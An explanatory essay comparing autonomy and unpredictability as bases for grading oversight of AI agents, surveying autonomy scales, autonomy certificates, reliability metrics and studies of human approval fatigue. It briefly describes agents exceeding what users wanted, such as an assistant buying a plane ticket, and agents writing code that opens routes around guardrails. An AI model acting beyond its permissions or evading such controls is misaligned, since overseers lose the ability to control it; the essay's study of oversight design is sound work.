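# Should oversight of AI agents scale with their autonomy or with their unpredictability?

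## What graduated oversight is and what it could be based on

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps, to reach a goal someone has set. Oversight is all the measures people use to limit, watch, approve, stop or review an agent's actions. Graduated oversight means overseeing some agents more strictly than others, for example through narrower permissions, stronger isolation from other systems, closer monitoring or more frequent stops for a human decision. One possible basis for deciding how much oversight an agent gets is its autonomy, meaning how far it is set up to decide and act without human involvement. Another is its unpredictability, meaning how hard it is for the people responsible for it to foresee what it will do or when it will fail.

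### Agents and tools that only produce output

Most current agents are built around a language model. The model receives a goal and a description of the tools it may use, then writes a request to use one, such as a search of a customer database. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which writes the next request. This loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or something stops it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also describes controls on what the agent may do and logs of what it did, which surround this loop in most deployments.

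A chatbot or an image classifier without tools for taking actions gives its output to a person, and nothing further happens until that person acts. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a radiology program that classifies scans, which makes a radiologist slightly faster. An agent could also compile the report and ask the patient follow-up questions without supervision. The white paper also describes a hypothetical user who lives far from Japan and tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. If the assistant could only answer questions, the same mistake would have produced only an odd suggestion.

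*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an AI agent and noted that even the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as accomplishing tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic describes them as language models that direct their own processes and tool use. Shavit and colleagues had already treated "agenticness" as a matter of degree, made up of goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution.

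Independence alone does not make a system an agent, since ordinary automation can also run without a person at each step. A monthly payroll script is not an agent, even if people rarely check it. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies adopting agents, distinguishes agents from automation by whether someone has fixed the execution in advance. It classes a fully scripted workflow as automation and says an agent may suit a job where the goal and constraints are clear but the steps are not.

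Autonomy and unpredictability, the two candidate bases for grading oversight, are both part of the idea of an agent. An agent is autonomous because it acts without a person directing each step, and much of its unpredictability arises because nobody has written out its behaviour beforehand. Since every agent has some of each, the two are easy to confuse.

### Why nobody can check everything

The number of agents alone rules out a human check on every action. UBS, the Swiss bank, said with its third-quarter results that employees were using more than 12,700 personal agents, according to PYMNTS's *UBS Employees Run 12,700 AI Agents as Bank Automation Accelerates* (2026). Microsoft has hundreds of thousands running internally and has had to build a central inventory to establish who owns them, according to RCPmag's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026).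 Davenport (2026) estimates in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that human review works for perhaps fewer than ten agents at once. That is an opinion, not a measurement, and the true figure must depend on how often the agents act. But even if one person could follow a hundred agents, UBS would need about 127 full-time reviewers.

Hiring those people would not solve the problem, because people catch less as they review more. In a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted among a coding agent's requests for permission. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published the result to support an automated alternative, and people guarding their own code may do better than the testers, who were not working on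 their own projects. Even so, the decline is hard to dismiss. The World Economic Forum playbook also warns that checkpoints can turn into routine approvals, that agents may act faster than anyone can review, and that supervisors may lack the expertise to judge what they see.

IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. The practical case for grading oversight is that careful attention is scarce, and an organisation that divides it evenly will give too much of it to routine tasks such as password resets.

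### Limits and attention

Measures of oversight fall into two groups, and they cost different things.

One group consists of limits that people set before the agent starts. Permissions are rules, enforced by software, on which data, tools and actions an agent may use. For instance, an agent may be allowed to read a customer database but not change it. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it, such as a sealed-off computer on which a coding agent can run its programs. These limits work even when nobody is watching, but they take effort to set up and prevent some useful work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

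A written instruction to the model is a weaker control than blocking a tool, because an agent told never to open the personnel files can still open them. IMDA advises organisations to block the tool outright wherever they can.

The other group consists of approval, monitoring and audits, which take place during or after a run. Approval is a decision by a person or another system to let a proposed action go ahead, so it comes before the action takes effect. Monitoring means observing an agent's actions during or after a run to detect and respond to problems. Much of it can be automatic, with software raising an alert when an agent does something unusual. Monitoring may come in time to halt the next action, or only in time to repair the last one. An audit is a later review of the records, often of a sample. It helps mainly by showing what to change, because the agent may already have taken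 a harmful action, such as sending money it should not have sent.

Limits and attention can substitute for each other. Nobody needs to watch an agent for payroll mistakes if it cannot access the payroll, and IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review where the limits are unreliable. One agent may therefore have very tight permissions and hardly any monitoring, while another has the reverse, and it would be odd to call either simply "more overseen". Limits and attention need not be graded on the same basis.

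### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Take a coding agent with the job of finding out why an online shop's checkout keeps failing.

An agent's autonomy depends on whether it must ask before each step or can carry on alone. Scales of autonomy often grade this by the user's role, and one widely used scale has five roles, from operator to observer. An agent's action space is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow, such as only reading files, or also changing them and deploying the new code. IMDA defines the two separately, and its examples show that an agent with a larger action space can have less autonomy. One example agent can search and read any file without asking but cannot write to any. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step.

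Capability is what the agent is able to accomplish, which in this example means whether it is good enough to find the fault. Changing its permissions does not change its capability. IMDA lists "capabilities" as another name for the action space, whereas the World Economic Forum playbook distinguishes what an agent can do from what an organisation has authorised it to do. The second usage is more helpful because a highly capable agent can have a tiny action space.

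An agent is unpredictable to the extent that its developers cannot foresee its behavior. If the agent misdiagnoses every fault in one old part of the code and almost none elsewhere, it is incompetent in that part, but its developers know where to expect errors. An agent that makes the same number of wrong diagnoses, scattered across the program without a pattern, is equally accurate but less predictable. Stakes, finally, are the size and reversibility of the harm an error could cause. A bad fix in a test copy wastes an hour, while the same fix in the live shop could permanently lose orders.

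The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), the report that preceded the playbook, defines predictability more narrowly, as the stability and repeatability of behaviour. By this definition, a deterministic agent, which gives identical outputs for identical inputs, is highly predictable. Repeatability helps but is not enough, because a program can make the same mistake every time on a kind of input that nobody thought to test, and the first occurrence will still be a surprise. Researchers therefore look at several signs of reliability, such as how well results hold up when irrelevant details change and whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

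Organisations also learn about autonomy and unpredictability in different ways. The 2025 report calls autonomy and authority (its term for the action space) design choices, and a manager can look up whether an agent needs approval before it sends an email. To find out how an agent will fail, the organisation has to test it or watch it work. However, IMDA warns that more autonomy can bring more unpredictability, and it recommends holding agents to a fixed procedure partly to make them more consistent. If autonomy and unpredictability always rose together, the choice between them would hardly matter, and an organisation could use whichever was easier to observe.

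Another problem with grading oversight by autonomy is that human approval, a form of oversight, itself reduces an agent's autonomy. If a rule requires an approval step for highly autonomous agents, adding the step makes the agent less autonomous, and the rule would then seem to no longer require it. The rule makes sense only if it refers to the autonomy an agent would have without the added oversight.

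Companies already use different criteria to graduate oversight. Dayos, an automation firm in one of IMDA's case studies, sets oversight for each IT request according to how severe a mistake could be, whether it could be undone and whether human review is feasible. Its agent resolves password resets without an engineer, though a sample is audited every two weeks. It may diagnose a failed connection between two systems, but an engineer must approve the repair. It does not handle changes to live systems or security settings. The drug company MSD, in another case study, instead grades whole agents by five levels of agency, which account for human oversight and the scope of permissions. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, while those at the higher levels undergo architecture review and testing. The World Economic Forum's 2025 report says that governance should scale with autonomy, authority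 and complexity, and also calls for human approval in "high-risk or less predictable settings".

### Four ways to pay an invoice

An example makes the disagreement easier to see. A company wants software to process its suppliers' invoices and can choose among four systems. Each reads the invoice, matches it to a purchase order, works out the amount due and prepares the payment. The systems differ in who releases the money and in where they make mistakes.

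| | Errs almost only on foreign-currency invoices | Errs on any kind of invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Pays suppliers alone | Clustered payer | Scattered payer |
| Prepares payments for a clerk to check | Clustered preparer | Scattered preparer |

The clustered systems might use an exchange rate from the wrong day or mistake Canadian dollars for American ones, but the company knows they are almost always right on domestic invoices. The scattered systems might drop a digit from an electricity bill one day and pay a cancelled order the next, and the staff have found no pattern in their errors. The preparers have a human backstop (a person who already checks a system's output before it takes effect) in the clerk, but the payers have none. In this example, all four systems handle the same mix of invoices and err equally often overall, so they don't differ in accuracy or in the size of the sums they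 handle.

If oversight scales with autonomy, the company should watch both payers more closely than both preparers, and watch the two payers equally. If it scales with unpredictability, the company should watch both scattered systems more closely than both clustered ones, whether or not a clerk is there. Both rules put the scattered payer in the top group and the clustered preparer in the bottom group, but they rank the clustered payer and the scattered preparer in opposite orders.

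Either system could reasonably be put first. The clustered payer's mistakes go to the bank without review, but the company knows where to look for them and could take away the system's permission to pay in foreign currency while leaving the rest of its work alone. The scattered preparer's payments go through a clerk, but no comparable rule would catch its errors, and a clerk who releases one correct payment after another is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers. How much the clerk helps depends on how many errors the clerk finds.

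The company may also be sorting the wrong thing. If it overpays a regular supplier, it can usually settle the difference on the next bill, but if it sends a large sum to a fraudster's account, the money may be gone within the hour. Someone who thinks oversight should depend on the stakes would start with the invoices and hold back large payments that couldn't be recovered, whichever system had prepared them. They would consider autonomy or unpredictability only where it changed the chance of a serious loss.

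## Scales of agent autonomy and how they are measured

Scaling oversight with autonomy requires a way to rank agents by autonomy. Researchers have proposed several scales, mostly with five or six levels. Some measure only how much a person takes part in the agent's work, while others also include what the agent can do or where it runs. What a scale measures determines which kinds of oversight can sensibly increase with the level.

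### From undersea vehicles to AI agents

The idea of levels comes from engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how an operator's job changes as a computer takes over more of the remote control of undersea vehicles. Its levels of automation ran from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything, and later scales have kept that progression.

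The most familiar of these is for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), first issued in 2014, has six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car can steer and accelerate, but the driver must stay engaged. A Level 3 car does all the driving under certain conditions but needs a driver who is ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under specified conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4, according to *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026). Nobody drives them now, so moving to Level 5 would only widen the range of trips they can make. The driving scale therefore combines two things in one number, the human's share of the work and the conditions under which the car can drive itself.

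The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), after reviewing many Pentagon-funded studies of them. The board argued that an unmanned aircraft performs several functions at once, and that the split between computer and operator differs from one function to the next and changes during a mission. The aircraft might follow its waypoints unaided while a person decides whether the plan still makes sense, which puts it at more than one level at the same time. The board also said that levels had drawn designers' attention to the machine and away from its operators, which had produced brittle systems that needed extra staff. It wanted designers to set out who performs each function in each phase of a mission.

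The same difficulty arises with a coding agent that may edit files freely but must ask before deploying. A single autonomy level would overstate its freedom to deploy if high and understate its freedom to edit if low. The board was concerned with design, not with how to allocate oversight. For oversight, one level per agent may be enough to decide which agents to review first, but deciding which actions need approval requires a separate level for each function.

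### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the scale that fits AI agents most directly. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it on five levels by the role that remains for the user. To show that the level is separate from the agent's abilities, the paper describes one agent at every level. The agent has the same model, tools and computer each time, and receives the same request for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

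| Level | User's role | How the research gets done | Controls the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request | Control of the plan; invoking the agent or approving its actions beforehand |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two agree on a plan and divide the work | Taking over or handing back work at any point; a shared view of progress |
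| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and consults the user on sources and direction | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent | Approval of consequential actions; setting the conditions under which the agent must ask |
| 5 | Observer | The agent turns the request into a finished report alone | An emergency off switch |

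The user loses the most control between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, a collaborator who sees the agent inventing references can take over the work and finish it. At level 3, a consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may have no way to step in directly. By level 5, the user can read a log of what the agent is doing but can respond only by shutting it down.

Feng and colleagues suggest level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise and level 4 for jobs with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except for agents in closed environments, such as simulations, and material so complicated that human intervention would make the result worse. At level 4, they worry that users may stop paying attention and approve everything. Unless the user has listed in advance which actions need consent, the agent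 also has to recognise consequential actions itself, and if it misses one, the user has no chance to refuse it.

The levels do not depend on the action space, so an agent whose only tool is a calculator can rank high if it works all day without supervision. They also do not depend on whether the user is a person, because Feng and colleagues apply the word "user" to whoever or whatever makes the initial request, including another AI agent. In their example, a chatbot calls on a specialised medical agent and so becomes its user. If the medical agent checked with the chatbot at every step, it could qualify for a low level even though no human was following the exchange. Anyone who uses the scale to decide on human oversight has to trace the chain of requests back to the nearest person and count only that person's involvement.

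### Autonomy as one property among several

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to agents in general. Its scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or system in charge of it) dictates, to A.5, where it can perform all tasks without oversight or control. At A.2, the principal must be ready to take over at any time. At A.3, the agent handles most tasks but relies on the principal for critical decisions, and at A.4, it handles everything by itself in certain circumstances.

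Besides autonomy, they grade the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue, its generality across kinds of task, and its efficacy, meaning how much it can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 for efficacy in any environment. One with a narrow set of actions scores E.1 in a simulation and E.3 in the physical world.

Two of their examples show why the extra properties matter. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that could operate a computer, both get A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets E.1 for efficacy because it can affect nothing outside its game, whereas Claude gets E.3. If oversight depended on autonomy alone, both systems would get the same amount.

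The two scales are not interchangeable, so an agent's autonomy level means little unless the scale is named. Feng and colleagues' level 5 keeps an activity log and an off switch, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.5 excludes oversight altogether. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe what an agent "can" do, so their levels partly reflect capability, whereas Feng and colleagues describe only how developers have set the agent up. A highly capable agent that has to ask before every step is clearly at level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but its level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's is debatable.

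### Three ways to measure autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose assisted evaluation, which finds the least help an agent needs to do its job acceptably. The evaluator chooses a set of test tasks and a pass mark. The agent starts alone, and if it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, it repeats the tasks with a standby user, human or AI, who may approve or reject its actions as a level 4 user would. If it fails again, the user also offers advice and preferences, as at level 3, and the help increases each round until the agent passes. The user logs every intervention, and the evaluator assigns a level from the log. Reaching level 1 takes five rounds, so an evaluator can save money by starting at the level that seems most likely and moving up or down.

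Suppose the pass mark is 90%, and an agent completes 70% of the tasks alone, 84% with approvals and 93% with advice. That makes it a level 3 agent. If the evaluator lowers the pass mark to 80%, the agent moves to level 4 with no change to its design.

This is a problem for a theory that treats autonomy as independent of capability. An agent working alone may fail because it stops to wait for an approval that never comes or because it does the work badly, and only the first reason depends on how its developers set it up. An error-prone invoice agent that pays suppliers with nobody checking could miss the pass mark and be assigned a low level, even though it has full autonomy in actual use. A reader could tell the two kinds of failure apart from the interaction logs, but not from the level alone. Feng and colleagues only sketch the procedure and report no trial results.

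*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) assesses autonomy by inspecting the code that connects a model to its tools. It uses AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scores applications from low to high autonomy on five attributes: the actions available, the environment, how the agents' interactions are organised, how much a human is involved, and how well people can see what the system is doing. Much of this depends on settings. For example, AutoGen lets a developer choose whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never.

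Three researchers scored ten applications. They placed seven in the most autonomous category for human involvement and eight in the most autonomous category for actions, generally because those eight could run arbitrary code. The method doesn't require running the agents, so it takes few resources, and an organisation can use it before an agent can do any damage. The scoring also showed how much the framework's defaults matter, since most developers had kept them. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that kept code inside a protected container.

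The raters agreed reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement). Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions. Developers had added their own tools and other frameworks, which made it hard to work out from the code what each system could do.

Even a clear setting can give the wrong impression of an agent's autonomy. An AutoGen agent that consults a person after every step may still continue after a delay if its developer has configured an automatic reply, and an application can have one agent talk to the user while many others work out of sight. Cihon and colleagues also wonder how to compare an agent that needs approval after every mouse click with one that needs it only after trying several ways of finding information. They suspect the answer depends on which actions the approval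 covers. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses the interaction between user and agent, on which their levels are based.

**Observed use.** Evaluators can also record what happens when people use the agent, including how long it works between interventions and how often users reject or interrupt its actions, as Anthropic has done with its coding agent. These records capture behaviour that appears only in real use, but they also depend on how the user behaves. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers who let most of the dangerous commands through were formally approvers, which put the agent at level 4, but in practice it was close to level 5.

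Someone comparing two products would want to treat the effect of inattentive users as a measurement error and remove it, but someone deciding how much oversight a deployed agent needs would want to keep it, because only the checking that actually happens protects the company. Observed use can't be used to decide how to oversee an agent on its first day, when there is nothing yet to observe. Inspecting the code before launch and observing use afterwards would give more information than either method alone.

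### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate so that other people can rely on an agent's assigned level. The certificate is a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. An outside body would issue it, perhaps a government institute, a non-profit evaluator or a company.

To get a certificate, the developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence and argument that the agent behaves at the stated level of autonomy and no higher. The format comes from safety cases, which argue that a system is safe for a particular use. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the issuer would grant the certificate; otherwise, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case and try again. Other developers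 and agents could read the certificate alongside the agent's other technical details.

Certificates could direct testing to the agent's long-term planning at levels 4 and 5, and often to whether the agent consults its user at the right times at levels 2 and 3, where testing is most useful. Certificates would also help people who combine agents into teams. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or audit their team.

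A certificate covers one configuration. If the developer adds a tool that can alter a database, or moves the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, the certificate may no longer hold, and the developer has to apply for renewal with an updated agent and an updated case. Minor changes could go through faster. Tying renewal to changes rather than the calendar is sensible, but it could mean a lot of paperwork when companies replace their agents' models several times a year. It also misses changes in user behavior. Users can grow bored and begin to approve everything, and the certificate would stay valid even though the human involvement it describes had disappeared.

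### The case for grading by autonomy

Developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, so an employer or a regulator can demand a particular level and expect to get it. This may be one reason why both the EU's AI Act and Singapore's framework use the concept. Nobody can eliminate an agent's surprising errors just by choosing to. Autonomy can also be assessed before anything goes wrong. A company with a new agent has no history of failures to study, but it can find out whether anyone will see a payment before it is sent.

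Autonomy also marks the point at which a mistake stops being a suggestion. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars, and a medical system that suggests diagnoses to a doctor with one that administers treatment through connected devices. The underlying models could be identical. A doctor can reject a bad diagnosis, but nobody is in a position to reject a dose that the system has already given. (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves file this difference under efficacy, which shows how loosely the field has drawn its boundaries.)

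*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels, the model picks between branches, then chooses tools and their inputs, then decides whether to continue and with which step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues also examine how handing over more control affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, notably assistance and efficiency, but errors at one step carry over into the next, and actions that look safe separately can combine into something harmful.

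Mitchell and colleagues object to the top level of autonomy because human guardrails cover only what people thought of. Developers who control the code an agent can use can block it from communicating with outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code can open routes they never considered. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms in full autonomy, and they favour systems that leave people some control. Some people hope that a fully autonomous artificial general intelligence would solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that such a system, if anyone builds it, should also remain under some human control. They cite a 1980 incident in which American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found that the alarm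 was false.

The conclusion is plausible for systems like that one, but the evidence is thinner for ordinary agents. Mitchell and colleagues drew on research literature, product descriptions and news reports, and did not compare failures among agents at different levels of autonomy. The 1980 alarm is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is little help in deciding whether an agent that books meetings should be at level 3 or level 4. Part of the argument is also about unpredictability. Mitchell and colleagues fear handing over control largely because people cannot foresee what the agent will do with it, so their argument would be much weaker against a highly autonomous system whose behaviour was well understood.

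Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy in two ways. In their ranking, a model reaches the top level by creating and executing new code, which coding agents now do routinely. Most of the applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected in early 2025 could already do it. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues limit the term to systems that write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", which is a much better definition. It also makes their argument depend more on the constraints and less on the human's role, since a coding agent in a secure sandbox could then work unattended all night without being fully autonomous.

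### When approval lowers the level

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that an agent can gain autonomy only if people direct or oversee it less often or less strongly. They also recommend matching the strength of oversight to the agent's autonomy. Both claims are reasonable, but they are hard to combine when oversight means human approval.

A bank might require human approval for every consequential action by a level 5 agent but only occasional audits for a level 4 agent. If the bank starts using a level 5 agent, the approval step turns it into a level 4 agent. The agent then needs only audits, so the bank removes the approval step, which returns the agent to level 5.

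The bank can break the loop by grading the level the department wants before adding any controls. Its rule then sets a ceiling, since no agent may run at level 5 without approval. A certificate also sets a maximum. The ceiling is coherent, but it doesn't distinguish between agents. Two departments that ask for level 5 will both get level 4, even if one agent sorts the canteen's menus and the other moves customers' money. To decide which agent could safely run without an approver, the bank needs to know more than the level, such as how much harm an error could do or how well anyone can foresee one.

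Lowering an agent's autonomy level may also improve safety less than it appears to. Feng and colleagues give the example of a test of whether an agent can earn money by itself. A safety framework might class a level 5 agent that passes as more dangerous than a level 4 agent that fails. But if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval from its user to succeed, the risks are much the same. A bank that adds an approval step changes the agent's level, but it reduces the risk only if the approver sometimes refuses.

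Many other controls do not change an agent's autonomy level, because they do not require a human decision during the run. A level 5 agent stays at level 5 if the bank sandboxes it, narrows its permissions, caps its spending or tests its planning more thoroughly before launch. Logs, automatic alerts and an off switch are also compatible with level 5. So is approval by separate software, if autonomy means the absence of *human* involvement. The bank can strengthen all of these controls as the level rises without reducing the autonomy that called for them. There is a good case for doing so, because the less a person does during the run, the more the bank depends on what it arranged beforehand and what it can detect afterwards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mostly recommend controls of this kind, with periodic review for A.1 agents and continuous monitoring, backed by a means of override, for A.4.

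This works only if the scale of autonomy measures human involvement and nothing else. Cihon and colleagues also count the environment and the visibility of the system as parts of autonomy, so an agent's score falls when its developer puts it in a container or gives users a dashboard. Sandboxing and monitoring then create the same loop as approval. Their broader score may be a useful summary of how loosely people control an agent at present, but it is a bad basis for deciding what controls to add.

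Even the clearest autonomy scale does not measure how often an agent makes mistakes. Feng and colleagues note that a fairly weak agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks, while a very capable one may have to consult its user constantly, so a high level does not show whether an agent is competent. The two invoice agents that pay suppliers without a clerk are at the same level, although one makes mistakes almost only on foreign-currency invoices and the other makes them on any kind of invoice. Assisted evaluation comes closest to measuring how often an agent fails, since an agent with a 90% pass mark can fail at most one test task in ten. But both agents could pass with the same score, and the company would still not know which invoices to check.

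## Measures of unpredictability and what they show

Unpredictability has no equivalent of the five-level autonomy scale. Researchers measure several aspects of it, such as whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task or whether it is less confident when it is wrong. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Why agents surprise people

One reason agents are unpredictable is that a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so an agent may finish a task once and fail the identical task later. Developers can switch off much of that randomness in some models, but rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers still affect the output. Small deviations can grow over a long task. In Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated business for a long time, every model had some runs that got stuck in failure loops and never recovered,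 according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

Agents can also react to changes that should make no difference. If a supplier relabels "amount due" as "balance payable", an agent that has handled that supplier's invoices correctly for a year might pay the wrong amount. Running the agent repeatedly on the old invoices would not have revealed the problem.

Language models often fail at a task after succeeding at a similar hard one, and people tend not to expect this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the experiment with 758 consultants that gave this "jagged frontier" its name. A model's help greatly improved the consultants' work on tasks within the model's abilities, but made their work worse on a task that looked no harder but was beyond those abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found uneven reliability even on elementary prompts, where a basic error can spoil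 a longer job that depends on the answer.

Agents and their surroundings also change over time. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability must define failure, state the operating conditions and provide evidence, which holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. A company that replaces the model, edits the prompt or connects a new tool has to retest whatever the change affects. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no component has failed by itself. Reliability is even harder to establish for agents that retain what they learn, because their behaviour can change without an update.

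How predictable an agent is also depends on who is predicting. Lassiter and Bent describe a study of users whose expectations of agents often did not match what the agents did. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it, which the researchers called "prompt gambling". The developers of the same agents would presumably have been less puzzled. An agent can also become more predictable without changing, as people learn more about it. If the staff discover that the scattered payer drops digits only from invoices scanned at an angle, its errors no longer look scattered to them, and they can set those invoices aside beforehand. For oversight, the predictions that matter are those of the people who could act on them.

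### Measuring consistency

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed set of measures. It draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to define twelve metrics for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. "Predictability" here means only how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, which is narrower than the everyday meaning.

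Outcome consistency measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. The evaluator runs each task several times, calculates (2*p* − 1)² from the task's success rate *p*, and averages the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in five runs out of five scores 1 on that task. Four successes give a *p* of 0.8 and a score of 0.36, and three give a score of 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because the metric measures only repeatability.

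Two agents can both be right 60% of the time but differ in consistency. An agent that solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 on every attempt scores 1 for consistency. An agent with a 60% chance on every task would score 0.04 over many runs (with only five runs per task, luck would raise this to about 0.23). Rabanser and colleagues regard the first as far more manageable because it fails on the same tasks each time, so someone can investigate those failures.

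That is true only if someone can tell which 40 tasks fail. The scattered payer might misread a particular electricity bill the same way every time, and so earn a perfect consistency score, while the staff still could not guess which bill it would misread next. The score also rises with accuracy even when errors are random. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every task would score 0.81 in the long run. Outcome consistency therefore detects chance variation well but is a poor guide to whether people could recognise a pattern in the remaining errors.

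Trajectory consistency measures how similar an agent's steps are from one run to the next. Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests on one run, and reads, searches, edits and tests on the next. The first version of the metric compares how often each type of action occurs, so these runs score a perfect 1. The second version compares the order of the actions by counting the changes needed to turn one list into the other (two), dividing by the length of the longer list (four), and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.5. Varied routes make an agent harder to audit but can help it get around obstacles, so Rabanser and colleagues let practitioners leave this metric out.

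A fourth metric, resource consistency, measures how consistent an agent is in the time and money it uses. If a task costs $1 on average with a standard deviation of 50 cents, the ratio of the standard deviation to the average is 0.5, which the formula converts to a score of about 0.61.

### Measuring robustness and confidence

The robustness metrics divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its accuracy under the original ones. An agent that completes 80% of tasks with the original wording and 60% after rewording has a prompt robustness of 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better after the change. They calculate similar ratios for tool failures, such as a search service that times out, and for harmless format changes, such as "14:00:00" becoming "2:00 PM". Because the ratio compares averages, it can miss some instability.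 If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, its score would still be 1.

To measure confidence, the evaluator asks the agent after each task how sure it is that it succeeded, on a scale from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely these ratings match the agent's actual success rate. If an agent gives 90% confidence on 20 tasks and gets 11 of them right, its accuracy is 55%, the gap is 35 points and its calibration score is 0.65. When an agent gives a range of confidence levels, the evaluator groups similar ones and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

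Discrimination measures whether an agent's confidence is higher for successes than for failures. Suppose an agent succeeds at two tasks, with confidence of 90% and 60%, and fails at two, with confidence of 70% and 30%. The success has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the score is 0.75. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5.

A calibrated agent may still not help a reviewer decide what to check. If it is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which results are wrong. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates successes from failures. It treats a success as 1 and a failure as 0, squares the gap between the confidence and the outcome, averages the squares and subtracts the average from 1. Over ten tasks with seven successes,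 the agent that always gives 70% would score 0.79. One that gave 95% to the seven successes and 30% to the three failures would score 0.97.

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to state their confidence after finishing a task, because users of commercial models usually can't access the internal probabilities that other methods need. This timing limits how useful the answers are for oversight. A reviewer can check a draft report if the agent's confidence is low, but can't stop a payment the agent has already made.

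The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It excludes safety, which is reported separately as how often an agent breaks its constraints and how severe the violations are. In an average, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well.

### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, with refunds and booking changes. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the 26 verified ones. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also tried five rewordings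 of each task, with typos and abbreviations, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered data formats.

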